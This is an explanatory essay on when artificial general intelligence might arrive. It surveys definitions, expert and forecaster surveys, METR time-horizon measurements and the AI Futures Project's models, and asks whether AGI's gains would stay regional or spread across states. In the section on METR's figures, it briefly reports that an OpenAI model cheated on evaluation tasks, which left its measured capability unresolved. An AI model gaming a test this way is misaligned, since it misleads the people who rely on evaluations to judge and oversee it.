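# When artificial general intelligence could arrive, and whether its effects would stay in one region or spread to all states

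## What counts as AGI, and how far its effects could spread

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as skilled people. AI companies, academic researchers and forecasters with good track records all publish forecasts of when it will exist, and their central estimates range from the next few years to the end of this century. A second debate, mostly among economists and security analysts, is about whether the wealth from AGI and its military uses would stay with the firm, region or country that builds it, or reach most of the world's states. Both debates are muddled because people use "AGI" to mean several different events and "spread" to mean several different processes.

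### One name for several events

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review written for the US research organisation RAND, lists eight definitions now in use. Several are based on the work a system can do. The charter of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, uses the phrase "most economically valuable work" without specifying how much "most" is. The AI researcher Dan Hendrycks and his co-authors instead score a system against a well-educated adult in ten areas of cognition, and the 2025 model GPT-5 scored 57%. Other writers set the threshold at the automation of AI research itself. "Transformative AI" is defined by its effects rather than its abilities, and must change society at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did.

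However AGI is defined, Sarma and colleagues distinguish three dates, in this order: when a capability first exists, probably inside the company that developed it; when organisations build it into their products and routines; and when it shows up in productivity figures, labour markets or relations between states. So a computer scientist who expects AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs before 2045 may both be right.

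Some people think AGI has already arrived, or nearly has. In September 2026 OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, hinted that the company's new Astra model might open the AGI era, according to Insider.gr's *Bloomberg*, a Greek version of a Bloomberg article. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) reported that when the news outlet Cybernews polled 103 AI researchers in October, 22.3% answered that AGI already exists. The sample is small, and the poll defined AGI fairly leniently, as a system that handles a wide range of intellectual tasks, including tasks outside its training, at least as well as a well-trained person. The definition set no limit on cost and did not require the system to handle every intellectual task.

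### The tests behind the main forecasts

AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, California, has surveyed researchers who publish at leading AI conferences since 2016. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the 2023 round, which used two definitions. *High-level machine intelligence* arrives when machines, without human help, can do every task better and more cheaply than people. *Full automation of labour* arrives when machines could do the same for every occupation. For both, respondents had to ignore work where being human is itself an advantage, such as jury service, and judge what would be feasible, whether or not anyone adopted it.

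Since occupations consist of tasks, high-level machine intelligence and full automation of labour look nearly identical, yet researchers expect the second decades later. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), the latest survey round, answered in December 2024, put the first at 2042 and the second at 2098. Secondary accounts often blur the definitions. The RAND review, which AI models drafted and human researchers checked, describes full automation of labour as requiring deployment in the economy. The survey's instructions rule out that reading, although Grace and colleagues concede that some respondents may have adopted it. An older survey by Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom also defined "high-level machine intelligence" much less strictly, as machines that can carry out most professions as well as a typical human.

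The website Metaculus combines the forecasts of many volunteers, and it needs conditions that someone can check. Metaculus' *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised* set four, all within the reach of a typical college-educated person. A single system must:

- pass a Turing test, in which judges try to tell it from a human in conversation, at the standard of an existing competition, the Loebner Silver Prize;
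- score at least 90% on Winograd schemas, sentences whose ambiguous pronouns only common sense can resolve;
- reach the 75th percentile of students on the mathematics section of the SAT, the US college entrance examination, working from images of the pages;
- learn the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* and explore all 24 of its rooms after less than 100 hours of play.

Metaculus has since retitled the question to refer to "weakly general" AI. A separate question, on the first "general AI system", sets a higher bar. *When will the first general AI system be devised*, a copy of that question on the prediction-market site Manifold, lists the conditions. The system must pass a two-hour Turing test with judges who set out to unmask the machine, assemble a detailed model car from written instructions, average 90% on a broad set of expert questions with no subject below 75%, and score 90% on interview-level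 programming problems. *Shrinking AGI timelines*, by the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, describes this test as both too strict and too loose, since one system could fail it because it lacks robotic skill yet do remote office work well, and another could pass it without being able to complete a long project or produce a new scientific idea.

The Forecasting Research Institute runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, a monthly survey of AI scientists, economists, policy researchers, people in the industry, and superforecasters, who have a measured record of accuracy. According to the panel's first paper, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), most of the superforecasters earned the label by finishing in the top 2% in one year of a forecasting tournament run by a US intelligence research agency. In spring 2026 the panel considered a commercially available system that beats the 90th-percentile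 professional, at 2025 levels of performance, in every mainly non-physical occupation. The system must do so on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in each occupation, and running it may cost no more than five times the equivalent human labour. According to the institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), panellists forecast when more than half of the panel would agree that such a system exists, so their dates include some time for argument and recognition.

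In *AI Futures Model* (2025), forecasters at the AI Futures Project, a small research group, "basically abandon" the term AGI in favour of narrower milestones. The one they forecast most closely is the *automated coder*, an AI that can replace all the programmers at a company trying to build AGI. More exactly, if a present-day company ran this AI on 5% of its compute (its chips and computing time) and had no human programmers, work would go as fast as it would with human programmers and no AI help. An automated coder need not be able to draft a contract or plan a budget. The group's nearest equivalent to AGI is a later milestone, a system that could automate 95% of remote-work jobs in the United States, given a large technology company's resources and three months of preparation.

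| Test | Source | Physical work | Cost limit | What fixes the date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-level machine intelligence | Grace and colleagues | Included | Cheaper than human workers | Feasibility for every task |
| Full automation of labour | Grace and colleagues | Included | Cheaper than human workers | Feasibility for every occupation |
| "Weakly general" AI | Metaculus | None | None | First public description |
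| "General AI system" | Manifold | Model-car assembly | None | First public description |
| The expert panel's AGI | Forecasting Research Institute | Excluded | Five times human cost | Agreement of most panellists |
| Automated coder | AI Futures Project | Excluded | 5% of the developer's compute | Existence, even if only inside the company |

These differences can reverse the order in which systems reach the milestones. A model that did all office work very well but could not guide a robot hand would meet the expert panel's conditions and fail the harder Metaculus test. A highly capable system that cost fifty times a human salary might pass both Metaculus tests but none of the tests with a price limit.

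### Medians, ranges and conditions

A forecast of when AGI will arrive is a curve that gives, for each year, the chance that it has arrived by then. The *median* is the year in which the curve reaches 50%. A forecaster with a median of 2040 thinks AGI is as likely to come after that year as before it, which is not the same as predicting that it will arrive in 2040.

A group's forecast also depends on how its members' probability curves are combined. Suppose three people put the chance of AGI by 2050 at 5%, 10% and 90%. The median is 10% and the average is 35%. The Forecasting Research Institute reports the median. In its 2023 analysis, AI Impacts fitted a smooth curve to three points from each respondent and then averaged the curves. Both methods are valid, but they can give noticeably different years from the same answers. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of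 AI timelines?*, reworked the AI Impacts data and found that, for the early years, the median was always below the average. A minority of respondents with high near-term probabilities pulls the average up.

A range can describe uncertainty within a single forecast or disagreement between people. In mid-2025, Metaculus' *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020) showed a median of May 2027 and a range from December 2025 to May 2030. This range describes uncertainty within one combined forecast, which put a quarter of its probability before the earlier date and a quarter after the later one, including 1.5% on dates beyond 2200. When Adamczewski merged the AI Impacts questions on tasks and occupations, the median expert gave a 20% chance of full automation by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103. The experts disagreed about these chances, and the middle half of their estimates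 for 2048 ranged from 1% to 60%. He advises quoting two points on the curve rather than one median year, which seems right given how much one year leaves out.

A *conditional forecast* holds only if something else happens, and the expert panel's headline result is of this type. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most panellists will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. *If* that happens, the median year is 2050. It is tempting to read this as a 50% chance by 2050, and it is not. Imagine 100 possible futures. AGI arrives before 2100 in 80 of them, and in half of those 80 it has arrived by 2050. That makes 40 futures out of 100:

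0.80 × 0.50 = 0.40, or a 40% chance by 2050.

Multiplying the panel's other conditional chances by 80% in the same way lowers 25% by 2039 to 20%, and 75% by 2065 to 60%. The overall chance therefore reaches 50% between 2050 and 2065, probably in the late 2050s if the probability builds up evenly. This is slightly rough because the panel's 80% and its 2050 are medians of separate answers, and the expert in the middle on one question may not be in the middle on the other.

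The AI Impacts forecast for high-level machine intelligence is also conditional, because respondents had to assume that "human scientific activity continues without major negative disruption". The survey didn't ask how likely such a disruption is, so a similar multiplication can't remove the condition. Readers who think a large war or a long halt to AI research is a real possibility have reason to expect a somewhat later date than the published one.

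### From one region to the state system

The *state system* is all the world's states taken together, with no government above them. No authority can order the builder of AGI to share it, or forbid a rival to copy it. How far the effects travel therefore depends on what firms and governments choose to sell, share, steal or block. They could settle at any of four scales:

- A company, or a cluster of firms in one region. The developer and its neighbours keep most of the profits and the best models. The San Francisco area, home to OpenAI and its competitor Anthropic, is an obvious candidate.
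- One country. Businesses across the builder's economy use AGI, its treasury taxes the proceeds and its armed forces have military versions, while other states go without or make do with weaker systems.
- A bloc of allies. The builder's government lets partners in and keeps rivals out.
- The whole state system. Most states, the builder's rivals among them, use AGI and earn a substantial share of what it produces, even if few of them could build it.

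AGI's economic and military effects might not spread equally far. For example, a company might sell an AGI model in a hundred countries while its government keeps exclusive use of the version that can attack computer networks.

*Diffusion* is economists' term for the spread of a technology from its place of invention to other firms, regions and countries. It covers actual use, not just availability. AGI would probably be a *general-purpose technology*, one that improves over time and finds uses across most of the economy, as electricity did. Such technologies can take a long time to raise productivity. In US manufacturing, sector-wide gains came two to four decades after factories first adopted electricity, according to research cited by Sarma and colleagues. Sarma and colleagues doubt that AI will be as slow, because software travels over existing networks (ChatGPT had 100 million users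 within two months) and a capable enough AI could help with its own introduction. *My AI Opinions*, a 2026 post by Scott Alexander on his blog Astral Codex Ten, estimates the delay between AI that *could* do 90% of knowledge-work jobs and AI that actually does half of them. It gives a 25% chance of less than three years and a 50% chance of less than ten. These figures are one person's judgement, but they separate ability from use more clearly than most forecasts do.

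### Building, access and gains

The ability to build AGI, access to it, and the gains from using it can spread at very different speeds. Building AGI requires compute, specialised engineers and know-how. Access requires only a way to use the finished system, either a paid online service or an open-weight model, whose trained parameters the developer has published so that anyone with enough hardware can run it. The gains could include higher output, new medicines or better weapons.

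If an American company built AGI and rented it out worldwide, a hospital in Portugal could have access within a week. The hospital would not benefit until doctors changed how they work and regulators approved, and part of the gains would go back to the United States as fees. Portugal would be no more able to build such a system than before. Even a government that obtained a copy of the model could lack the chips to run it for more than a few ministries. Rented access would be worth less to an army than to a hospital, because the owner could switch it off in a crisis. Sarma and colleagues also note that legal, regulatory or strategic constraints could keep an AGI-level system inside its company for some time, which would delay access for everyone else.

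*Superpowers and AGI* (2026), a study of US–China competition from the think tank Center for a New American Security, argues that neither country would become dominant merely by building AGI. The state would also have to use the system for valuable tasks, at a cost that compares well with other ways of doing them, and it might sometimes fail to do so. The study covers four phases: both countries pursue AGI, one is on the verge of it, only one has it, and both have it. The third phase matters most for whether AGI's effects would spread, but nobody knows whether it would last weeks or decades, or whether outsiders could tell that it had begun.

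When AGI arrives and how far its effects spread influence each other. If it arrives within a few years, its builder will very probably be one of the handful of companies that lead today. If it takes until 2050, the lead could change hands several times, and cheaper compute could bring the work within reach of more states. A one-year lead means little if the technology improves slowly and rivals copy it. It could matter a great deal if AI speeds up the research that yields better AI, and the leader gains what Bostrom calls a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to let one actor dominate the world. Governments that fear exclusion may also bring AGI forward by pouring money into their own projects, or delay it by denying one another chips. Which test of AGI is most useful depends on who is asking. For a race between laboratories, the date that matters most is probably the arrival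 of an automated coder. For a country that will only ever buy AGI, the expert panel's test is more useful, since it counts only systems on sale at a tolerable price.

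## The case for AGI by about 2030

Most arguments for an early date begin with measurements from METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a non-profit that tests what AI models can do without supervision. METR measures a model's *time horizon*, which is the length of the tasks it can complete at a given success rate, usually 50%. Task length is the time a skilled human would need. The best models' horizon has grown from a few minutes in 2023 to about a working week in late 2026. People who expect AGI by about 2030 think the horizon will keep growing until AI does most AI research, and that progress will then speed up further.

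### How METR measures a time horizon

METR gives the same tasks to people and to models. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the page where the group posts its results, sets out the procedure. Contractors with about five years' experience in software, machine learning or cybersecurity attempt the tasks as fast as they can. For most tasks, the length is the geometric mean of the successful contractors' times. An AI model with tools for running code then tries each task six times, and reviewers check suspicious runs for cheating. Finally, METR fits a logistic curve to the results:

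P(success) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^β)

Here *t* is how long the task takes a human, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the formula gives a 50% chance of success, so *h* is the 50% horizon. The 80% horizon is the shorter task length at which the formula gives 80%.

A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people two hours, and models usually finish them several times faster. A model with that horizon succeeds about half the time on such tasks overall, but its odds vary from task to task. METR put the horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5 at 2 hours 17 minutes. The model always succeeded on about a third of the tasks near that length, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

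METR (2026) re-measured 14 models in January 2026 on an enlarged set of 228 tasks. The first five rows below come from those measurements. The figure for Claude Opus 4.6 comes from a review of METR's method on the blog emptysqua.re.

| Model | Released | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours |
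| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours 34 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5 hours 20 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | at least 16 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | about a working week |

The later figures are much less certain than the early ones. For Opus 4.5, the confidence interval runs from under 3 hours to over 12. METR had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks that take people eight hours or more, and estimated the rest. In March 2026 it corrected a statistical mistake that had affected its results. METR had nearly run out of hard tasks by the time it tested Anthropic's Mythos Preview. According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, only 5 of the 228 tasks take people 16 hours or longer. In June METR could not settle on a figure for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol because the model cheated. Its horizon was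 about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure, 71 hours if METR left those runs out, and more than 270 hours if cheating counted as success.

METR responded by adding longer and more open-ended tasks, which Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) introduced on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. The table's last row comes from press coverage of that update. Faisal (2026) cites the technology publication The Information for both the working-week figure and a doubling time of roughly 3.6 months in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*.

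### Extending the trend

The measured growth rate of the time horizon depends on the starting date. In January, METR found a doubling time of 196 days for 2019 to 2025, 131 days for models released since 2023 and 89 days for those released since 2024. Some of the apparent acceleration came from a change in METR's test tasks. The new set lowered the horizons of two GPT-4 versions by 35% and 57% and raised GPT-5's by 55%, which steepened the trend. With the old tasks, the doubling time since 2024 was 109 days.

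A rate of about four months is a common compromise. Two AI Futures Project forecasters settled on current rates of 4 and 4.5 months in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), after including models up to Opus 4.6.

Sixteen hours in spring 2026 is a convenient starting point for extending the trend. A working month is 167 hours and a working year about 2,000, so the number of doublings still to come is:

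log₂(167 / 16) ≈ 3.4 for a month, and log₂(2,000 / 16) ≈ 7 for a year.

Counting from the release of Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 gives these dates:

| Doubling time | Data window | Month-long tasks | Year-long tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 89 days | Models since 2024 | February 2027 | December 2027 |
| 4 months | Forecasters' estimate, early 2026 | May 2027 | August 2028 |
| 196 days | 2019 to 2025 | January 2028 | January 2030 |

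The November figures allow a rough check. If models can do tasks that take a 40-hour week in September 2026, and that length doubles every 3.6 months, they would reach month-long tasks in April 2027 and year-long ones in May 2028, close to the dates in the table's middle row.

The bottom row matters most to the case for 2030 because it shows AI reaching year-long tasks around the start of that year even if growth returns to the slower trend of 2019 to 2025. Such a return is quite possible. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post responding to the January figures, links the fast pace since 2024 to reinforcement learning, a method of training by trial and error. Companies could expand it quickly while it used little of their compute. The post predicts that growth will slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes a sizeable share, but its median forecast for AGI was still about three years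 away.

These dates are very uncertain. Sixteen hours was the limit of what METR could measure in the spring, so the true starting point could be much higher or lower. But if the real figure was 8 hours, each date would be only one doubling later, or four months on the middle row.

A 50% success rate is also too low for most jobs. METR says that the 80% horizon has grown at a very similar pace, so a stricter standard mainly adds delay. If a model's 80% horizon is a fifth of its 50% horizon, the 80% horizon would reach any given length 2.3 doublings later, or about nine months at the four-month rate.

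The kind of task METR measures is a harder problem. Its main series covers software, machine learning and cybersecurity tasks with clear instructions and answers that a program can check. The human completion times come from people new to the project, who are slower than the staff who would normally do the work. METR found similar exponential growth in other fields, but from very different levels, and models did worse when the work was messy or when people judged the whole result. The November update included tasks of that sort. Models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

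OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates from internal records that between March and October the success rate of the company's agents rose from 23% to 46% on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on four-to-eight-hour tasks. This suggests a 50% horizon of about three hours for real research, compared with a working week on METR's tasks. That gap is nearly four doublings, which, at one doubling every four months, would make every date in the table about 15 months later, provided the horizon for real work grows as fast as METR's. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that it grows more slowly, because OpenAI's real-work horizon at 80% success rose far less from June to October than extrapolations of METR's chart predicted. If he is right, the gap is widening, and METR's trend is a poor guide to when AI will do most intellectual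 work.

### How the AI Futures Project turns trends into dates

The AI Futures Project uses a fuller model to forecast when an automated coder, an AI that could replace a company's programmers, will arrive. The model measures progress in *effective compute*, which counts better training methods as if they were additional chips. It first estimates how much effective compute an automated coder would need, and then when a leading company will have that much. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) describes three ways of making the first estimate.

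The original method extrapolates the trend in METR's time horizon to the length at which AI could replace the programmers, but nobody knows what that length is. In April 2026 Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the project, lowered his requirement from an 80% horizon of three years to one year because Opus 4.6 had impressed him. At a four-month doubling time, that change brings the date forward by about six months. Forecasters also disagree about whether each doubling should be faster than the last, and the model's date depends heavily on this.

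The group now prefers to extrapolate *coding uplift*, the factor by which AI speeds up a company's programmers. An uplift of 1 means no help, so the forecasters track uplift minus 1 and assume that it doubles at a steady rate. In August Kokotajlo's median estimates were a current uplift of 2, a doubling time of five months and an uplift of 20 for an automated coder:

log₂((20 − 1) / (2 − 1)) ≈ 4.25 doublings, or about 21 months, which gives May 2028.

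Kokotajlo's figure of 2 for current uplift combines conflicting evidence. An internal Anthropic survey in April gave an average of 4, while an earlier METR study found between 1.04 and 1.2. METR thought its result was too low, because people who expected AI to help them were less willing to take part. Starting from 1.2 instead of 2 moves the date to May 2029. An error in the doubling time changes the date more. If uplift doubles every ten months rather than every five, starting from 2 gives early 2030.

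The last method uses revenue. So far, the leading AI developer's annual revenue has risen tenfold for every 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined benchmark score from the research group Epoch AI. The forecasters extend that relationship and guess how much a company would be earning when it first had an automated coder. They give this method less weight than coding uplift because revenue also depends on profit margins and on how much compute a company devotes to customers.

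Each forecaster assigns weights to the three methods. The model then simulates how AI assistance, the number of human researchers and the supply of compute would change the pace of research. Runs with different assumptions produce a range of dates, which each forecaster adjusts by judgement. Brendan Halstead, for instance, thought the model's 70% chance of an automated coder by January 2030 was overconfident and lowered it to 60%. Eli Lifland, a leading member of the forecasting group Samotsvety, moved his dates later to allow for unknown mistakes and shortages of training data.

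All three methods gave similar dates, which made Kokotajlo somewhat more confident. I would not put much weight on the agreement, because the same few people chose the inputs for each method.

 The forecasters themselves concede that their existing views may have influenced those choices.

### Earlier medians and the AI 2027 scenario

The project became known for *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario published in April 2025. A fictional American company, OpenBrain, automates its programming and then its research, with a Chinese rival about six months behind, and AI progress accelerates sharply during 2027. In the podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (AXRP, 2026), Lifland said the team wanted the story to be as plausible as its level of detail allowed. Its dates were close to Kokotajlo's median forecast when they began writing. Lifland's median for a comparable coding milestone was 2030.

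When the AI Futures Project launched its current forecasting model at the end of 2025, Kokotajlo's median for an automated coder was late 2029 and Lifland's was early 2032. By April 2026 they had moved to mid-2028 and mid-2030. METR's revised tasks had shown faster growth, new AI models had kept up with it, and Kokotajlo had lowered the horizon he required. The group also pointed to Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, which was earning more than $2.5 billion a year nine months after its release.

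The August dates were slightly earlier again, with Kokotajlo giving a 50% chance that a *superhuman AI researcher* would arrive before 2029. The group defines its arrival as the point at which a company would rather have only AI researchers than a team of the best human researchers with no AI. The group judged that events were moving at about 75% of the pace in *AI 2027*, which would put the automated coder in mid-2027. In November, the forecasts jumped because the group had new evidence about how much AI was already speeding up research.

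### The research feedback loop

Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, explains the feedback argument, which is based on recursive self-improvement (RSI). A company hands much of its coding and experimentation to its AI, so the next, more capable model arrives sooner. That model takes on more of the work, and the one after it arrives sooner still.

A hypothetical example shows why this could bring AGI forward so sharply. If a new generation of models takes 12 months to develop, and each generation speeds up research enough to shorten the next wait by 30%, the waits are 12 months, 8.4, 5.9 and so on. Their total never exceeds 12 / (1 − 0.7) = 40 months, however many generations follow. But if each improvement is also harder to find than the last, by just enough to cancel the help from AI, every wait stays at 12 months. The argument therefore depends on whether AI's contribution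 grows faster than the difficulty of the remaining problems.

The supply of chips could also slow progress, since even brilliant researchers have to wait for experiments to run. Those who expect a rapid take-off think better software could keep the loop going without a matching increase in hardware. Under that assumption, a simple model by the researcher Tom Davidson projects superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, in about a year.

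METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) persuaded several forecasters that the feedback loop of AI speeding up AI research had begun. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, and guessed that AI accounted for some 80% of the acceleration. Cotra's *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) makes the boldest version of the argument, that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment. It is uncertain whether the acceleration will compound, since one doubling of speed over a year doesn't show that another will follow.

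### The November forecasts

Five days after the assessment came out, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) announced in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that they all now expected a superhuman AI researcher in 2027. They also gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would exist before 2028, a milestone at least as demanding as most definitions of AGI. These forecasts assume no substantial deliberate slowdown, which matters because several AI companies have endorsed a call to slow down.

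The group calculated from METR's figures that AI was making overall progress 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be. This is a much larger effect than making each employee 1.7 times as productive, because staff are only one of the inputs to research. The forecasters then tried several extrapolations to estimate when the superhuman AI researcher would arrive. Extending recent gains in *research taste*, the ability to choose experiments worth running, gave July or September 2027. Using Anthropic's data on how much of its research AI had automated gave late 2027, and extending employees' reports of how much AI speeds up their work gave mid-2028.

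The earliest date, February 2027, came from the group's main model after the group discarded every simulated future that didn't fit the 1.7 figure. This date is also the hardest to trust, because in August even Kokotajlo's version of the model had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November. If the present was so unlikely under the model, its structure may be wrong, and discarding most of its runs doesn't fix that. Lifland and colleagues looked for the fault but reached no firm conclusion. The simpler extrapolations avoid this problem, but several rely on data from one company, and their later dates fit the evidence at least as well.

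The blogger Zvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, accepts most of the reasoning but puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. He warns that small differences in how fast progress accelerates can greatly change the date. He would still be surprised if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028, assuming no slowdown.

### What company leaders expect

In early 2025 the heads of AI companies were predicting AGI within two to five years, or between 2027 and 2030, according to 80,000 Hours. Their more recent statements tend to concern automated research. OpenAI is aiming for an AI researcher that can advance deep learning and alignment by March 2028, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* This is a target, which a company can set even if it expects to miss it. The Decoder reported in May 2026 that Jack Clark,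 a co-founder of Anthropic, put the chance of an AI building its own successor with no human involvement at about 30% by 2027 and roughly 60% by the end of 2028.

Cotra reports that Anthropic has also told investors, in the filing for its stock-market listing, that it "may imminently meet" its own threshold for dramatic acceleration. The threshold requires that progress be twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much, and that AI plausibly be the cause. Cotra thinks the company has already met it.

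Company leaders know things that outsiders don't. When METR visited Anthropic, the company had three unreleased models that were better than anything the public had seen. The AI Futures Project argues that some insiders' expectation of an automated coder by 2029 is some evidence for it, because if no insiders thought it possible, that would be a good reason to doubt it. But seeing the next model early is most useful for predicting the next year. It helps much less in predicting whether progress will meet an obstacle in 2028 or 2029.

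The companies also have much to gain from being believed. Anthropic released its data to METR while preparing what could be the largest share sale in history, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, and a company on the verge of AGI is worth far more than one selling office software. METR takes no payment for its assessments, but it depends on the companies for access. Some of what the companies say doesn't fit the sales motive, such as the call in September by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, for the industry to slow down. His co-founder Sam McCandlish, in a statement carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), defended removing much of the evidence from METR's report, partly because it could show competitors how to go faster. He may be right about that,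 but outsiders still can't check the evidence behind the most aggressive forecasts.

80,000 Hours judges that the leaders have been among the most accurate about recent progress, but too optimistic. It expects AGI to arrive later than they say, perhaps by only a few years. Adding a few years to their predictions from early 2025 puts AGI between the end of this decade and the early 2030s.

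## The case for AGI in the 2030s, at mid-century or later

Large groups of researchers and forecasters expect AGI later than AI companies and the AI Futures Project do. Volunteers on Metaculus expect it in the early 2030s, AI researchers with published work expect it around 2042, and the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel expects it at mid-century or a little after. Most of the detailed arguments for a long wait come from a few well-known critics. Some think current AI lacks an important ability, some expect growth in computing power to slow, and others think institutions will need decades to absorb the technology.

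### The expert panel

The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel about AGI between 20 April and 11 May 2026. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most panellists will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Assuming they do, the median expert gave a 25% chance that this will happen by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. Superforecasters also gave an 80% chance of agreement before 2100, with a slightly earlier median year of 2047 if it happens.

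Without the condition, the superforecasters' figures work out to roughly a 40% chance by 2047. In 2022, according to 80,000 Hours, a group of 33 superforecasters gave AGI a 25% chance by 2048. They used the harder Metaculus test, which includes robotic skill, so the definition explains some of the difference. The rest is probably a change of mind after ChatGPT.

The panel has already underestimated progress on software. The institute asked when an AI model would succeed 80% of the time on software tasks that take a human expert at least eight hours. The median expert answered 2030, the median superforecaster 2028 and the median member of the public 2037. When the survey opened, the record was 1.5 hours, and experts expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On 8 May, before the survey had closed, METR published a figure of 3.1 hours for Claude Mythos Preview. If that figure doubles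 every four months, it would reach eight hours in less than six months, so the milestone that experts expected in 2030 may have arrived in autumn 2026.

The implication for the 2050 forecast is less clear. The median expert expected AI to handle day-long software tasks about 20 years before AGI, and so presumably thought most of the difficulty lay elsewhere. Someone with that view could accept a four-year error on software and still expect a long wait for AI that outperforms lawyers, managers and teachers. But anyone who thinks skill at software will carry over to other office work should think the panel's date is too late.

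The experts also disagreed widely, which the medians don't show. Sarma and colleagues report the panel's estimates of the chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem, one of a set of famous unsolved questions in mathematics, by 2040. A quarter of the experts put the chance at 81% or more, and another quarter put it at 30% or less.

Some of the panel's results are easy to misread because they are members' forecasts of what other members will say. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*, the average expert expected 23% of panellists to say in 2030 that AI most closely matched a "rapid" progress scenario. The institute's report first presented this as a 23% chance of rapid progress, but was corrected after a blogger pointed out the difference.

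### Surveys of AI researchers

AI Impacts surveys far more people, and its respondents' forecasts have moved much closer to the present. In 2016 the researchers' combined forecast gave high-level machine intelligence, the milestone that covers every task, a 50% chance by 2061. The later rounds gave these dates:

| Survey round | Researchers | 50% chance for every task | 50% chance for every occupation |
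|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 |
| 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 2098 |

Grace and colleagues ran the 2023 survey round, which forecast a 10% chance that machines could do every task by 2027. The 2024 round was not published until September 2026. Portfolio reports that AI Impacts emailed 19,874 addresses of people who had published at six leading venues in 2023. About 10% answered, and 1,580 responses remained after the researchers removed people they had invited by mistake.

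Respondents gave the 2042 date in December 2024, when no public model had a time horizon of even an hour on METR's tasks. Between the last two rounds, the researchers' forecast moved five years earlier in a little over one year. If they have kept revising at that pace, their forecast today would be in the 2030s. That is a guess, since forecasts don't always move in one direction. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports on a 2019 survey of 296 researchers, some of whom had also answered in 2016. The repeat respondents' combined forecast for high-level machine intelligence moved later, from 2062 to 2076.

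The sample probably leans towards later dates as well. Frontier companies now publish less at the venues from which AI Impacts draws its names, so their staff are likely to be under-represented. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), based on 25 interviews from August and September 2025, found academics more sceptical than company researchers that AI could set off explosive growth in its own capabilities. Company researchers see unreleased models, but people who expect AGI soon are also more likely to work on it. Including more company researchers would make the survey better informed but not necessarily less biased.

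Individual researchers disagree by decades. Adamczewski examined the raw answers to AI Impacts' 2023 survey. Among respondents asked for the year in which high-level machine intelligence would reach a 50% chance, the middle 70% gave answers from 7 to 50 years away, or roughly 2030 to 2073. Many respondents put the chance that every occupation would be automated by 2080 or 2100 close to zero, and many others put it close to 100%. A median of mid-century or later can therefore be a date that few respondents believe in. Adamczewski combined the questions on tasks and occupations and got a date of 2073.

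Researchers' forecasts of when AI could do an AI researcher's job conflict especially sharply with the case for 2030. According to 80,000 Hours, the median researcher in 2023 gave a 5% chance that this would happen by 2033, and 10% by 2043. The AI Futures Project now expects a *superhuman* AI researcher in 2027. Some of the researchers may have been considering everything the job involves, including supervising students and choosing a field's direction. But different definitions cannot explain most of the gap, and the progress of 2026 makes 5% look far too low.

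### Metaculus

The volunteers on Metaculus have changed their forecasts more than the researchers have, moving them both earlier and later. Their median forecast for "weakly general" AI was 2050 in early 2020, October 2042 about two years later and January 2026 by early 2023, according to The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026*. Metaculus had not recognized such a system by the end of January 2026, and the question stayed open.

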